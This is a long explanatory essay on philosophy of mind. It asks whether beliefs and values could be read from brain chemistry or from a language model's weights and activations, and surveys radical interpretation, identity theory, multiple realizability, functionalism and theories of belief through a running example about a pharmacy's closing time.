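# Can a mind's beliefs and values be read from its chemistry? What belief means in humans and in artificial systems

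## The question and the terms it needs

Ana leaves her desk at half past five because she believes the pharmacy closes at six and wants to get there in time. Her brain also runs on chemical reactions, and a scientist describing them would not need words like "pharmacy" or "six". Philosophers of mind have long asked how these two descriptions fit together. They ask what a belief or a value is, and whether it is a state of the brain at all. They also ask whether someone who had only the physical description could work out what Ana believes and wants. Researchers now ask the same questions about language models, the artificial networks behind chatbots.

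Suppose a chemist has a complete chemical description of Ana's brain at half past five, down to the position of every molecule, but has never met Ana and can't ask her anything. The description has no entry for "pharmacy". That alone proves little, since a list of the ink marks on a page has no entry for their meaning either, and people can still read the page. But those people have learned a convention for what the marks mean, and nobody has taught the chemist one for molecules. Could she work out what the molecules mean without it? And if she found something to do with pharmacies and six o'clock, could she tell whether Ana believes the pharmacy closes at six, hopes it does, or is only wondering whether it does?

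### Beliefs, credences and values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude people have, roughly, whenever they take something to be the case. It needn't involve conviction or reflection; most people who own a desk have many mundane beliefs about what is on it. What Ana takes to be the case is a proposition, something a sentence expresses that can be true or false. "The pharmacy closes at six" and its Spanish translation express the same proposition. Belief is a propositional attitude, meaning a stance towards a proposition, and so are hope and doubt. Ana believes that the pharmacy closes at six, while the pharmacist's assistant may hope that it does and a neighbour may doubt it. The content of a mental state is what it is about, together with what it represents as being so.

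Someone reading a mind would need to identify both the proposition and the attitude toward it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in an AI system does not show whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding the whole proposition would not show whether the system holds it as a goal, a belief or a supposition. Beliefs and desires also differ in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world matches it. If the pharmacy closes at seven, Ana's belief is mistaken, but her wish is not mistaken even if she arrives late.

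While Ana was asleep last night, she still believed that the pharmacy closes at six. Philosophers call a belief occurrent when it is active in thought and dispositional (or standing) when the person holds it without thinking of it. A chemist would have to look for an event to find an occurrent belief, and for something lasting to find a dispositional one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds tacit beliefs, which a person has never considered but would accept at once. Ana has presumably never asked herself whether the pharmacy closes at eleven seconds past four in the morning. If she nonetheless believes that it doesn't, there may be no separate item in her head for that belief.

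Beliefs also come in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Decision theorists represent the strength of a desire with a number called utility, which has no natural zero or unit and is mostly used to compare outcomes. "Value" is a less precise term. It can mean an estimate of reward, such as a learning system's prediction of how well an action will turn out, a preference, like Ana's for arriving in time, or a moral conviction, such as the view that people ought to keep promises. These senses are different enough that a brain measurement that tracks reward estimates doesn't necessarily reveal a person's moral convictions.

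Credences and utilities jointly produce action, so it is hard to infer either one alone from what someone does. Suppose a pharmacy closes at either six or seven, and Ana's credence in six is *p*. Getting there in time is worth *v* to her, and leaving her work unfinished is a loss of *c*. If she leaves now, she gets *v* − *c* for sure. If she works until six, she reaches the pharmacy in time only if it closes at seven, which is worth (1 − *p*)*v* on average. Leaving is therefore better when *p* is greater than *c*/*v*. An observer who sees her leave, and assumes she chose well, learns only that her credence exceeds this ratio. She may be nearly sure of six and hate to break off her work, or she may think six unlikely but need the pharmacy so badly that she won't take the chance.

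### What there is to read in a brain and in a network

Nerve cells, or neurons, signal with brief electrical pulses. At most synapses, the junctions between neurons, a pulse makes one cell release a chemical that binds to receptor proteins on the next and makes that cell more or less likely to fire. Dopamine and serotonin act more diffusely, largely as neuromodulators, which alter the responses of many neurons rather than carrying a signal from one cell to the next. Synapses vary in strength, which depends on their proteins and changes with learning. Neurons form circuits, whose behaviour depends on which cells connect to which, and how strongly. A circuit's firing pattern is its activity across many cells at a given moment.

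"Neurochemistry" in the narrow sense means the levels and release of signalling chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin. In the broad sense it means the whole molecular state of the brain, including the proteins that set the strength of each synapse. The broad sense has to include where the molecules are as well as how many there are of each kind, because the counts would stay the same if the molecules were rearranged at random.

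Whether beliefs can be worked out from chemistry depends on which of the two senses of "chemistry" is meant. A narrow description of Ana records how the levels of chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin change in each region of her brain through the day. Suppose the pharmacy starts closing at seven instead of six, and Ana reads the notice. Her dopamine may change briefly as she reads, but it is hard to see how these levels could still show a week later whether she believes it closes at six or seven, along with everything else she might believe. The molecules at her synapses can vary in far more ways, and if learning leaves a lasting physical trace in her brain, the broad description includes it. Whether anyone could recognise the trace as that belief remains open. But someone who says that chemistry can't reveal a belief and someone who says that it must may simply mean different things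 by "chemistry".

A language model is easier to describe, because people built it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) outlines how one works. The model is a network of simple units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, transforms the sum and passes it on. Engineers train the network on enormous amounts of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step the network computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the prediction error. Further training on sample conversations, and on answers that people have ranked, turns this text-completer into a chatbot. The weights remain after training, while the activations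 are the numbers the network computes from a particular input to produce its output. To write a reply, the model repeatedly adds a token to the text and runs again on the longer text.

Given the words "The pharmacy closes at", a language model assigns some probability to "six". That probability is not obviously a credence that the pharmacy closes at six, since it also reflects how people tend to write about pharmacies. But the training method does not rule out that the model has such a credence. Millière and Buckner consider it a fallacy to infer, from the fact that training rewards predicting tokens, that the trained network does nothing else.

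The distinction between occurrent and dispositional belief has a rough counterpart in neural networks. Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in a network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights. In Ana, these would correspond to her firing patterns and her synapses, although her synapses change throughout the day, while a model's weights normally stay fixed once it is finished.

### Radical interpretation

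The philosopher David Lewis describes a classic form of the chemist's predicament in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagines someone who at first knows a man named Karl only as a physical system, and who wants to know what Karl believes, desires and means by his words. Lewis calls the physical facts P, and the problem is to solve for the rest given P.

P includes the masses and charges of Karl's particles, the light, sound and chemical substances he absorbs, his physical history, and the causal dependences among all these, so it covers what would have happened as well as what did. Ana's chemist has only part of this information about Ana, even if neurochemistry is understood broadly. Her information leaves out the notice on the pharmacy door and the afternoon last month when Ana read it.

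To work out Karl's beliefs and desires from P, Lewis uses what he calls the general theory of persons, a body of platitudes about how such states normally relate to evidence, to behaviour and to each other. He deliberately leaves out specialist science because, he argues, everyone shares the concept of belief, and defining it by a laboratory finding would change the subject. On this view, a discovery about dopamine can add to P but can't change what counts as believing something.

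He proposes six rules, two of which mainly constrain beliefs and desires. Under the Principle of Charity, the interpreter should ascribe to Karl roughly the beliefs he ought to have given his life history of evidence, including honest errors. More exactly, a single method of reasoning should lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his beliefs. A shared set of basic intrinsic values should likewise lead from our beliefs to our desires and from Karl's beliefs to his desires. All of this holds only approximately, since upbringing changes both reasoning and tastes. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should also give him good reasons for the movements he makes. Ideally, what he does should have the highest expected utility given those beliefs and desires.

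Ana's case shows why Lewis needs both. Her leaving at half past five shows only that *p* is greater than *c*/*v*. If P also includes the fact that she read "closes at 6" on the door and saw nothing to the contrary, then by Charity her credence is near 1, and her behaviour limits how much she can mind leaving her work. One act still leaves a wide range of possibilities, which a lifetime of acts would narrow.

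The other four rules bring in language:

- Truthfulness: Karl and the people he talks to should generally try to utter sentences only when they are true, and expect the same of each other.
- Generativity: the meanings ascribed to his sentences should follow from finitely many rules, preferably simple ones.
- Manifestation: what he is disposed to say should normally reflect what he believes.
- The Triangle Principle: his beliefs should come out the same in his language and in ours.

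Lewis is inclined to settle Karl's attitudes first, from his behaviour and his evidence, and to work out what his sentences mean afterwards.

Lewis uses his mighty knower of P to dramatise the question "how do the facts determine these facts?", not to offer a method that anyone could carry out. He presupposes that they do, so far as anything does, so two Karls exactly alike in P could not differ in what they believe. He calls this a minimal materialism, partly because it doesn't imply that anyone can state the facts about belief in the language of physics. He allows that where no interpretation satisfies all the rules perfectly, several compromises may do equally well, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he does not accept that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both fit the rules perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he says, this would only show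 that philosophers had not yet found all the rules. He calls this a credo and gives no argument for it.

Nine years later, Lewis decided he had defined the problem too narrowly. His *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) compares Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator. A certain hardware state counts as having a given number stored in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model generally. Lewis holds that a defective unit in that state still has the number in the register, even though the state does something else in that unit. Likewise, a state of Karl's might be the belief that he is a fool because of the role it usually plays in human beings, even if it plays an odd one in him. If Lewis is right, the chemist needs to know about other people's brains as well as Ana's.

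Lewis was replying to Donald Davidson, who had set out his own version of radical interpretation in 1973. Chalmers sums it up as solving for beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. That is nearly right, but Davidson's interpreter starts from slightly more than physical movement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the evidence is which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances, and holding a sentence true is already an attitude, if a minimal one. Ana holds a sentence true because of what it means and what she believes, and a stranger to her language knows neither. Davidson's solution is a form of charity, in which the interpreter assumes that Ana reasons more or less logically and that, on matters in plain view, she believes what the interpreter would believe in her place. If she holds a certain sentence true whenever a rabbit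 runs past, and at no other time, it is probably about a rabbit being there. The interpreter uses sentences like this to work out harder ones, such as those about closing times.

This procedure never involves examining Ana's brain. Davidson also accepted more indeterminacy than Lewis did. He thought that rival interpretations could fit all the evidence equally well, and he compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

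Chalmers's version, from a January 2025 draft, starts from computation. The task is to solve for an AI system's propositional attitudes, given the computational facts about it and the relevant facts about its surroundings. For a neural network, the computational facts are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Chalmers allows that "belief" and "desire" may be the wrong words for what this finds, and he is willing to speak of models and goals instead, which commits him to less about whether the system has a mind. The larger difference from Lewis is that nobody will ever have P, the full physical facts about Karl, whereas engineers have something close to the full computational facts about a network and can check what it would have done with a different input. Chalmers therefore treats interpretation as more of a real-life task, and proposes an eventual running log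 of a system's attitudes. He still expects some limits, because no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will halt, and a system's attitudes might sometimes depend on facts of that kind.

### Three questions that come apart

Whether chemistry reveals beliefs depends on at least three questions. One is what a belief is. It could be a representation stored in the head, a disposition to act and reason in certain ways, or whatever we would attribute to a person on the best interpretation of her. The answer determines what a chemist should look for and whether she should expect to find it in one place.

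Another question is whether someone with unlimited time and intelligence, given all the physical facts of some specified kind, could in principle read a belief from them. The answer can depend on which kind of facts is specified. Someone could consistently hold that Ana's dopamine and serotonin levels don't settle what she believes, that her whole molecular state doesn't quite settle it either, and that P does.

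Another question is whether anyone can read beliefs and values from a brain now, with existing scanners and software. Lewis thought that the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs but that no real investigator has those facts, so beliefs could be readable in principle without being readable in practice. Practical success would not settle the other questions either. A laboratory might train a program to tell from a brain scan, nine times out of ten, whether Ana expects to find the pharmacy open. The program could do this by detecting something that regularly accompanies the belief, and its makers would not need any view about what beliefs are.

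The practical obstacles also differ between Ana and a language model. Most of the data about Ana are out of reach. An engineer can copy every weight in the model and rerun any input, so the harder part is knowing which of those numbers, in which arrangement, would amount to a belief about closing times. Chalmers says that nobody has anything close to a complete theory of when a physical or computational state has a particular content. Ana's chemist would need that theory too.

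## Is a belief the same thing as a brain state?

The chemist's task would be simplest if the belief that the pharmacy closes at six were one particular kind of brain state. She could identify that kind of state once and then check anyone's brain for it. In the 1950s and 1960s, several philosophers proposed something close to this, called the identity theory.

### The identity theory

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place argued that consciousness is a process in the brain in the way that lightning is a motion of electric charges. "Lightning" and "a motion of electric charges" differ in meaning but refer to the same thing. J. J. C. Smart made the same claim about sensations in *Sensations and brain processes* (1959) and insisted that he meant strict identity. On this view, Ana can report what is going on in her mind while knowing nothing about neurons, just as people recognised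 and reported lightning long before anyone knew about electricity.

Place left beliefs out of his identity theory. He thought that believing or wanting something means being disposed to behave in certain ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* reports that he compared beliefs and desires to the horsepower of a car. In 1968, David Armstrong identified beliefs and desires with states of the brain, and Smart came to agree with him.

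Suppose neuroscientists found that everyone who believes the pharmacy closes at six has brain state B, and that nobody else does. This correlation would not be enough to show that the belief is B. Place points out that the tides correlate with the phases of the moon, yet nobody treats a record of the tides as a record of the moon's phases. He thinks we accept an identity when the scientific account directly explains the everyday observations. For example, we accept that lightning is an electric discharge because charges moving through the air produce the light that makes people report a flash. Likewise, B would have to explain the observations that lead us to credit Ana with the belief, such as her saying "six" when a colleague asks when the pharmacy closes.

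All this is compatible with the belief being a separate, non-physical thing that always accompanies B, but Smart rejects that view because it is less simple. The separate thing would need its own basic laws linking a certain arrangement of billions of neurons to one mental state, and these would be unlike any other basic laws known to science. He admits that no experiment could rule them out. No experiment could rule out a universe that began in 4004 BC with the fossils already in the rocks either, but scientists don't take that idea seriously because it leaves millions of facts unexplained. Smart's argument depends on there being no good independent reason to think that mind and brain are distinct, and most of his paper is a reply to supposed reasons to think so.

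The argument from causation suits beliefs better. Ana's belief helps to get her out of her chair. Her muscles contract because of signals from her nerves, and those signals have physical causes in turn. If her belief is not among these physical causes, it is hard to see what is left for it to do. Armstrong defined a mental state, in a passage that Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Materialism, Then and Now*, quotes, as a state of the person "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". Lewis turned the same idea into a short argument about experiences in 1966, and it carries over to belief:

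- What makes a state the belief that the pharmacy closes at six is its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects.
- Some state of the brain occupies that role.
- So that state of the brain is the belief.

This argument doesn't need Smart's appeal to simplicity. But scientists have to find out whether a brain state occupies the role, and they might find that different states occupy it in different people.

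### Types and tokens

Omar also believes the pharmacy closes at six, because someone told him on the phone. In one sense he and Ana have the same belief, and in another there are two beliefs, one in each head. Philosophers say there is one type and two tokens, just as the string "1 1 2" contains two types of numeral but three tokens.

Token identity is the claim that Ana's belief is some physical state of Ana, and Omar's is some physical state of Omar. Type identity is the stronger claim that the belief they share is a single kind of physical state. *The Brain State Identity Theory*, a philosophy textbook from LibreTexts, puts type identity in chemical terms, as the claim that having a given belief is having a brain with a specific neuro-chemical property, the same one in everyone. If that is true, a chemist who had learned to recognise the belief in Ana could also recognise it in Omar, whereas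 if only token identity is true, what she learned from Ana might not help her recognise it in him.

The answer may lie between these claims, because whether Ana and Omar are in the same kind of brain state could depend on how closely one looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the identity theory borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of hedges clipped into the shape of peacocks. Two of them have the same shape when seen from the path, but the twigs inside them are quite different.

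### Multiple realizability

The best-known argument against type identity comes from a 1967 essay by Hilary Putnam, reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain. If pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, all their brains must be capable of that same state, and the brain of any creature that can't feel pain must be incapable of it. Putnam grants that this is possible, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and turned out remarkably alike. But identity theorists make the same claim about every psychological state, so a single counterexample would refute them, such as hunger being a different physical state in mammals and octopuses. Putnam thinks it overwhelmingly probable that a counterexample exists. A defender could call "the mammal state or the octopus state" a single physical state, but Putnam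 dismisses this as ad hoc.

Octopuses have no views about pharmacies. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to the whole of psychology, where beliefs do much of the explaining. Applied to belief, it runs:

1. Creatures with physically different brains can share a belief.
2. If the belief is identical with one physical kind, every creature that has the belief must have a state of that kind.
3. No physical kind is common to all the creatures that can share it.
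4. So the belief is not identical with any physical kind.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and critics have attacked all three.

Lawrence Shapiro's objection concerns the first premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he compares a steel corkscrew with an aluminium one. The difference in metal doesn't matter to pulling corks, so he doesn't count them as two ways of realizing a corkscrew. He argues that things that do differ in ways that matter have little in common beyond a trivial description, such as "can catch mice", and that there is no good reason to put them in one scientific kind. This is persuasive about mousetraps, but less so about beliefs. People who believe that a shop closes at six, and want to get there in time, tend to set out before six. This holds whether they read the notice or heard the closing time by phone,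 and it is informative enough for us to predict what Ana and Omar will do this afternoon.

Jaegwon Kim replies by changing what the second premise requires. He accepts that no single physical kind covers all creatures and proposes local reductions instead, in which a creature with structure S is in mental state M if and only if it is in physical state P. Physicists already treat temperature this way. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, while in a solid, whose molecules can only vibrate in place, they identify it with something slightly different. Human pain could then be one physical kind and octopus pain another.

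Pober (2022), in *Reduce Them All*, objects that local reductions leave out what the different states share that makes them all pain. Kim answered that they all fall under the concept of pain, and Pober asks what about them makes this so. Ana's belief raises a further difficulty because she and Omar belong to the same species. If learning has wired their brains differently, the "local" kind may have to shrink to one person, or even to one person at one time, which would make the view hardly more than token identity.

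John Bickle has a reply to this too. The molecules of a gas in a single container pass through countless arrangements while its temperature stays steady. Physicists can still reduce temperature to something physical because the molecules' average energy stays constant across those arrangements. So physical variation doesn't rule out type identity, provided that something physical stays the same throughout. Nobody has yet identified what that would be for the belief that the pharmacy closes at six.

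William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale think that such common factors are easier to find than Putnam supposed, which would undermine the third premise. They argue that philosophers count hunger in a person and an octopus as the same mental state because of a rough similarity, but treat small anatomical differences between brains as differences in kind. If we describe minds and brains at the same level of detail, they argue, mental and neural kinds match up across species. They point out that neuroscientists study vision in other animals to learn about human vision, which would make little sense if the mechanisms had nothing in common. They call the philosophers' notion of a brain state a fiction, and suggest that neuroscientists mean something closer to activity in the same part or parts of the brain.

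Richard Brown (2006), in *What Is a Brain State?*, replies that knowing where activity occurs doesn't explain how it does its job, any more than "activity in the handle area" explains how a water pump works. The problem is worse for beliefs, because believing that the pharmacy closes at six and believing that it closes at seven presumably involve much the same parts of the brain. A description coarse enough to put Ana and Omar in the same state may therefore be too coarse to distinguish those two beliefs. A defender of type identity needs a level of detail that can group the two people and still separate the two beliefs, and the research on vision doesn't show that there is one.

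It is also unclear how much variation anyone has demonstrated. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, describes an experiment that seemed to show different brain tissue doing the same job. Researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could still see. But their sight was much poorer than that of ordinary ferrets, and the rewired tissue had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. So it isn't clear that the function was the same or that the tissue was different, as the argument requires. The LibreTexts author concludes that the identity theory is false because different brains store the same information in very different ways, but cites no study showing that they do.

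These doubts show that the third premise needs more evidence than it usually gets, at least for existing brains. Polger himself says that memory is probably multiply realizable, since humans rely on the hippocampus and bees on quite different structures called mushroom bodies, and he reports that opposition to reduction is still mainstream among philosophers of mind. Putnam's argument also covers merely possible creatures, including ones with silicon in their heads, and findings about ferrets cannot rule those out. But anyone who says that a silicon creature could share Ana's belief must already have some idea of what a belief is. Someone who thinks that beliefs are by nature states of living brains will reject the first premise for silicon, and the argument gives them no reason to change their mind.

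### Davidson's argument from rationality

Donald Davidson argued for token identity in 1970 without relying on examples such as octopuses or Martians. He called his view anomalous monism. It is monism because it holds that every mental event is a physical event, and anomalous because it holds that no strict laws link the mental to the physical. McGinn explains in *Are There Psychophysical Laws?* that a strict law is universal and has no exceptions. A generalization such as "People hurry when they think a shop is about to close" is therefore not a strict law, but at best a rule of thumb.

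Davidson's argument concerns events. Suppose Ana looks at the clock and realises that the pharmacy closes in half an hour, and her realisation causes her to stand up. Davidson holds that whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers both, and that no strict law mentions beliefs or realisations. The law that covers this case must therefore apply to Ana's realisation under a description in the vocabulary of physics. Any event with such a description is a physical event, so her realisation is a physical event. Earlier identity theorists had expected to discover laws connecting mental types with physical types, and to infer from them that particular mental events are physical events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* notes that Davidson's argument requires no evidence of such laws and works only if there are none.

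Davidson thinks no strict law can link brain states to beliefs, because we ascribe a person's beliefs together, under a standard of rationality that has no counterpart in physics. Suppose a neuroscientist announces a strict law that anyone in brain state B believes the pharmacy closes at six. Ana is in B, but she tells Omar that he has until seven, plans to set out at half past six, and is surprised to find the door locked. We would say that she believed it closed at seven, because this makes sense of her other attitudes and her actions, and we would conclude that the law has an exception. If we let the law overrule everything else we knew about her, Davidson thinks, we would no longer be talking about belief.

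The neuroscientist might answer that a good enough law would avoid this problem, because nobody in B would behave as Ana did. Davidson needs to show that such a law is impossible, not just that we haven't found one. Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, argues that Davidson doesn't succeed, because his "constitutive ideal of rationality" can mean different things and no consistent reading leads to his conclusion. Lewis's rules for interpreting Karl also require Karl to be roughly rational, yet Lewis still identified mental states with the physical states that occupy their roles. Other critics doubt that physics supplies a strict law for every case of causation. Some also ask whether, if the laws use only physical descriptions, it makes any difference to Ana's movements that her realisation was about a pharmacy.

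Davidson accepted that two events alike in every physical respect could not differ mentally. On his view, then, the complete physical facts determine what Ana believes, but no exact rule would let the chemist infer her belief from them.

### Functionalism and the silicon believer

Many philosophers took multiple realizability to show that identity theorists were wrong to classify mental states by their physical makeup. A mousetrap can be a spring and a bar, or a box with a door that drops, and both are mousetraps because of what they do. Functionalists similarly define a belief by its causes and effects. Reading the notice tends to produce the belief that the pharmacy closes at six. Together with a wish to get there, that belief makes someone set out early. Together with the thought that it is half past five, it produces the thought that half an hour is left. Putnam's version describes an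 organism by a table that gives, for each internal state and sensory input, the probability of the next state and of each movement. The table specifies states only by how they lead to one another and to behaviour, not by what they consist of, so even a body with an immaterial soul could fit it, as Putnam remarks.

Functionalists disagree about what a belief is. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block describes functionalism as the view that pain is identical to a functional state, whereas physicalists identify it with a physical one. On this view, Ana's belief is the state of having something inside her that plays the role, and she shares that state with Omar even if their brains differ. Armstrong and Lewis identify the belief with whatever plays the role, so their functionalism leads back to a local identity theory.

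According to functionalism, a silicon system would believe that the pharmacy closes at six if it had a state with the causes, effects and relations that define that belief. Functionalism does not imply that any such system exists, or that silicon could play the full role, which depends on what silicon can be made to do. Matching Ana's behaviour wouldn't be enough, because the role includes relations among internal states, although Putnam thinks that similar behaviour gives some reason to suspect similar organization. This claim about belief leaves open whether the system would feel anything.

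Whether a particular machine has beliefs also depends on how much detail the role includes. Pober distinguishes analytic functionalists, who take the roles from common sense, from psychofunctionalists, who add whatever a true scientific psychology discovers. A machine that learned closing times from notices, drew sensible conclusions and acted on them might meet the common-sense standard. If the role also includes the way human memories fade and interfere with one another, the same machine could fail, and so could a Martian. Putnam himself later gave up functionalism, arguing that creatures in different computational states can share a mental state, just as creatures in different physical states can.

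### Physical without being chemical

Two keys open Ana's front door, one brass and one steel. Each is a key to that door because of its shape, even though a chemist could list every atom in both. The shape is as physical as the metal, but no chemical classification sorts keys by the doors they open. If the door also has an electronic lock, a plastic card that differs from the keys in both material and shape may open it too.

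If type identity is true, everyone who believes that the pharmacy closes at six shares some kind of physical state, but that kind need not be chemical. Brown suggests that particular brain states are groups of neurons firing in synchrony, while the brain's chemistry sets background conditions such as being awake. He relies on experiments by Wolf Singer, who recorded from four sites in a cat's visual cortex while showing it moving bars of light. When two bars overlapped, all four sites responded. As the bars moved apart, the cells split into two groups, each firing in time with its own bar. Brown concedes that the theory is far from established, and the experiments tested vision rather than belief. A belief that persists during sleep also can't be a burst of firing. But if he is right even just about occurrent states, meaning those active at a given moment, levels of dopamine and serotonin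 are the wrong place to look for them.

The broader chemistry of synapses looks more promising, and Bickle has found evidence for type identity there. One molecular pathway helps turn short-term memories into lasting ones in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice, despite the differences between their brains. But the same pathway would presumably be active whether Ana had learned that the pharmacy closes at six or at seven. The pathway may be part of a chemical account of remembering in general, while one memory differs from another in which synapses changed.

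Kim would expect the chemist to need a separate dictionary for each kind of brain, and perhaps for each person. Davidson would say that Ana's realisation is somewhere in the chemist's data, but that no strict dictionary exists. A functionalist would have the chemist work out what causes each state and what it causes. To do that, she would need to know how Ana's brain would respond to things that haven't happened, such as a new notice on the pharmacy door. Even that may not be enough if what a belief is about depends partly on things outside the head.

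## Stored representation, disposition or interpretation: what a belief is

The dispute over identity was about what Ana's belief is made of, and both sides mostly assumed that she has one. A further question is what makes it true that she believes the pharmacy closes at six. Representationalists say it is a record stored in her brain. Dispositionalists say it is how she tends to act, think and feel. Interpretationists say it is that the account of her that makes the best sense of what she does attributes this belief to her.

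### The belief box

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content playing the right role. Jerry Fodor thought of these representations as sentences in a "language of thought", an unspoken inner code that all humans share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this code to a computer's machine language. When someone types 4 into a spreadsheet, the computer stores a string meaning "numerical value 4 in cell A1" and applies rules to that string to fill in other cells. On Fodor's view, Ana's brain stores a string that means "the pharmacy closes at six" and processes it in a similar way.

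Storing the sentence isn't enough to make it a belief, because Ana's brain could also store it as a hope. Stephen Stich explains in *A Content Theory of Belief* that a state counts as a belief because of its characteristic causes and effects, and that its content determines which belief it is. Philosophers often say that the sentence is in Ana's "belief box", a metaphor for this causal role.

To settle whether Ana believes the pharmacy closes at six, an investigator would have to find a structure in her brain, establish that it has that meaning, and show that her brain uses it as a belief. For instance, it should combine with the sight of the clock to produce the thought that half an hour is left. Ana's answer of "six" is good evidence that she has such a structure, but on this account her belief doesn't consist in being ready to give that answer.

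Fodor had two main reasons for thinking that the representations are sentences. People can think indefinitely many new thoughts, and anyone who can think that Ana is waiting for Omar can also think that Omar is waiting for Ana. Both facts make sense if thoughts consist of parts that the mind can rearrange. Maps have such parts too, though, and some representationalists think beliefs are more like maps. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, much as reading a new closing time seems to change many of Ana's beliefs without further effort. But people also have inconsistent beliefs, which are hard to draw on one map.

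Eric Schwitzgebel raises a problem for both versions in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012). He believes that there are eight planets, and it seems that he also believes there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than 127. If beliefs are stored sentences, his brain presumably stores a few of these and derives the rest when it needs them. That implies a sharp line between stored and derived beliefs, but nobody knows how to tell which side of it "more than four planets" falls on. If beliefs are maps, he seems to have too many of them, because a map represents everything that follows from there being eight planets, including mathematical consequences he has never worked out. A representationalist can reply that the line may be real even though psychologists can't yet find it, so the problem shows how much the theory has yet to explain but doesn't refute it.

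### A pattern of dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even while it sits dry in the jar. Early dispositionalists hoped to explain mental states in terms of behaviour, and held that to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true. But a belief leads to action only in combination with other beliefs and desires. Roderick Chisholm therefore objected in 1957 that nobody can list the behaviour that goes with a belief without mentioning other mental states. People also hide what they believe. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong might have done nothing to show it.

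Schwitzgebel's version, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), gives up on explaining belief in terms that mention no other mental states, and counts private thoughts and feelings as well as behaviour. He holds that each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. For Ana's belief the cluster would include:

- behavioural dispositions, such as saying "six" when someone asks, and setting out before six if she needs something
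- phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding the door locked at half past five
- cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that the pharmacy will be shut by the time she has had dinner.

Ana believes that the pharmacy closes at six if she matches this stereotype closely enough and in the right respects. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and how closely she must match depends partly on why someone is asking. She still has the belief if she fails to match the stereotype because she is stuck in a lift at half past five or is lying to Omar about the closing time. Schwitzgebel admits that he has no firm rule for which failures to excuse, but he points out that ordinary scientific generalizations also have open-ended exceptions. For example, rivers erode their outer banks at a bend unless they are frozen, the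 bank is too hard, and so on.

He thinks having a belief is like being extraverted. Something in an extravert's brain explains why she enjoys parties, but her extraversion is the pattern of enjoying parties, talking a lot and so on. To settle whether Ana has the belief, an investigator would need to know what she would do, think and feel in a wide range of situations. Data about her brain could help predict these dispositions, but an investigator who already knew them all would have nothing more to discover about what she believes.

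### The best interpretation

Interpretationists also care about patterns, but in outward behaviour that an observer could make sense of. Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a person will do. We take the "physical stance" when we use the laws of physics, for example to predict a diver's path to the water. We take the "design stance" when we assume that something will work as it should, as when we predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. We take the "intentional stance" when we ascribe beliefs and desires to a person and expect the person to act rationally on them. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if its behaviour is complex and hard to predict from the first two stances but falls into a fairly simple pattern from the third. It has a particular belief if ascribing that belief helps to capture the pattern. He accepts that a good enough chess computer would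 therefore have beliefs, perhaps including the belief that its opponent won't give up a rook for a pawn.

For Davidson, a believer is a being whose behaviour someone could, in principle, successfully interpret as rational speech and action. The interpreter has to make sense of the being's language and beliefs together. This test looks more demanding than Dennett's, since it is not obvious that a chess computer says anything.

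To settle Ana's case, we would therefore look at her behaviour in her surroundings and compare whole sets of beliefs and desires that we might ascribe to her. Her brain matters only insofar as it affects what she does. Dennett, like Davidson, accepts indeterminacy, so if two sets fit equally well and only one includes the belief about six o'clock, there may be no fact about whether she has it. A representationalist would want to examine her brain to find out whether she does.

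### Four hard cases

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), Schwitzgebel asks what Juliet, an imagined philosophy professor, believes about race and intelligence. She has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term her black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when one of them makes a good comment than when other students do, and her bias affects her grading.

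Philosophers disagree about what Juliet believes. Aaron Zimmerman thinks she believes in equality and that her biased reactions come from something less than belief. Tamar Gendler agrees, and calls this an "alief", an automatic and habitual response. David Hunter thinks Juliet believes the races are unequal and wishes she didn't. Brie Gertler suggests that she believes both, and Darrell Rowbottom that she switches back and forth. Schwitzgebel asks what, on Rowbottom's view, she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither. He thinks she is in between believing and not believing. This differs from having a middling credence, since she might bet heavily on equality. Someone predicting what she'll say in a debate can fairly say that she believes in equality, though a student she has marked down can fairly deny it.

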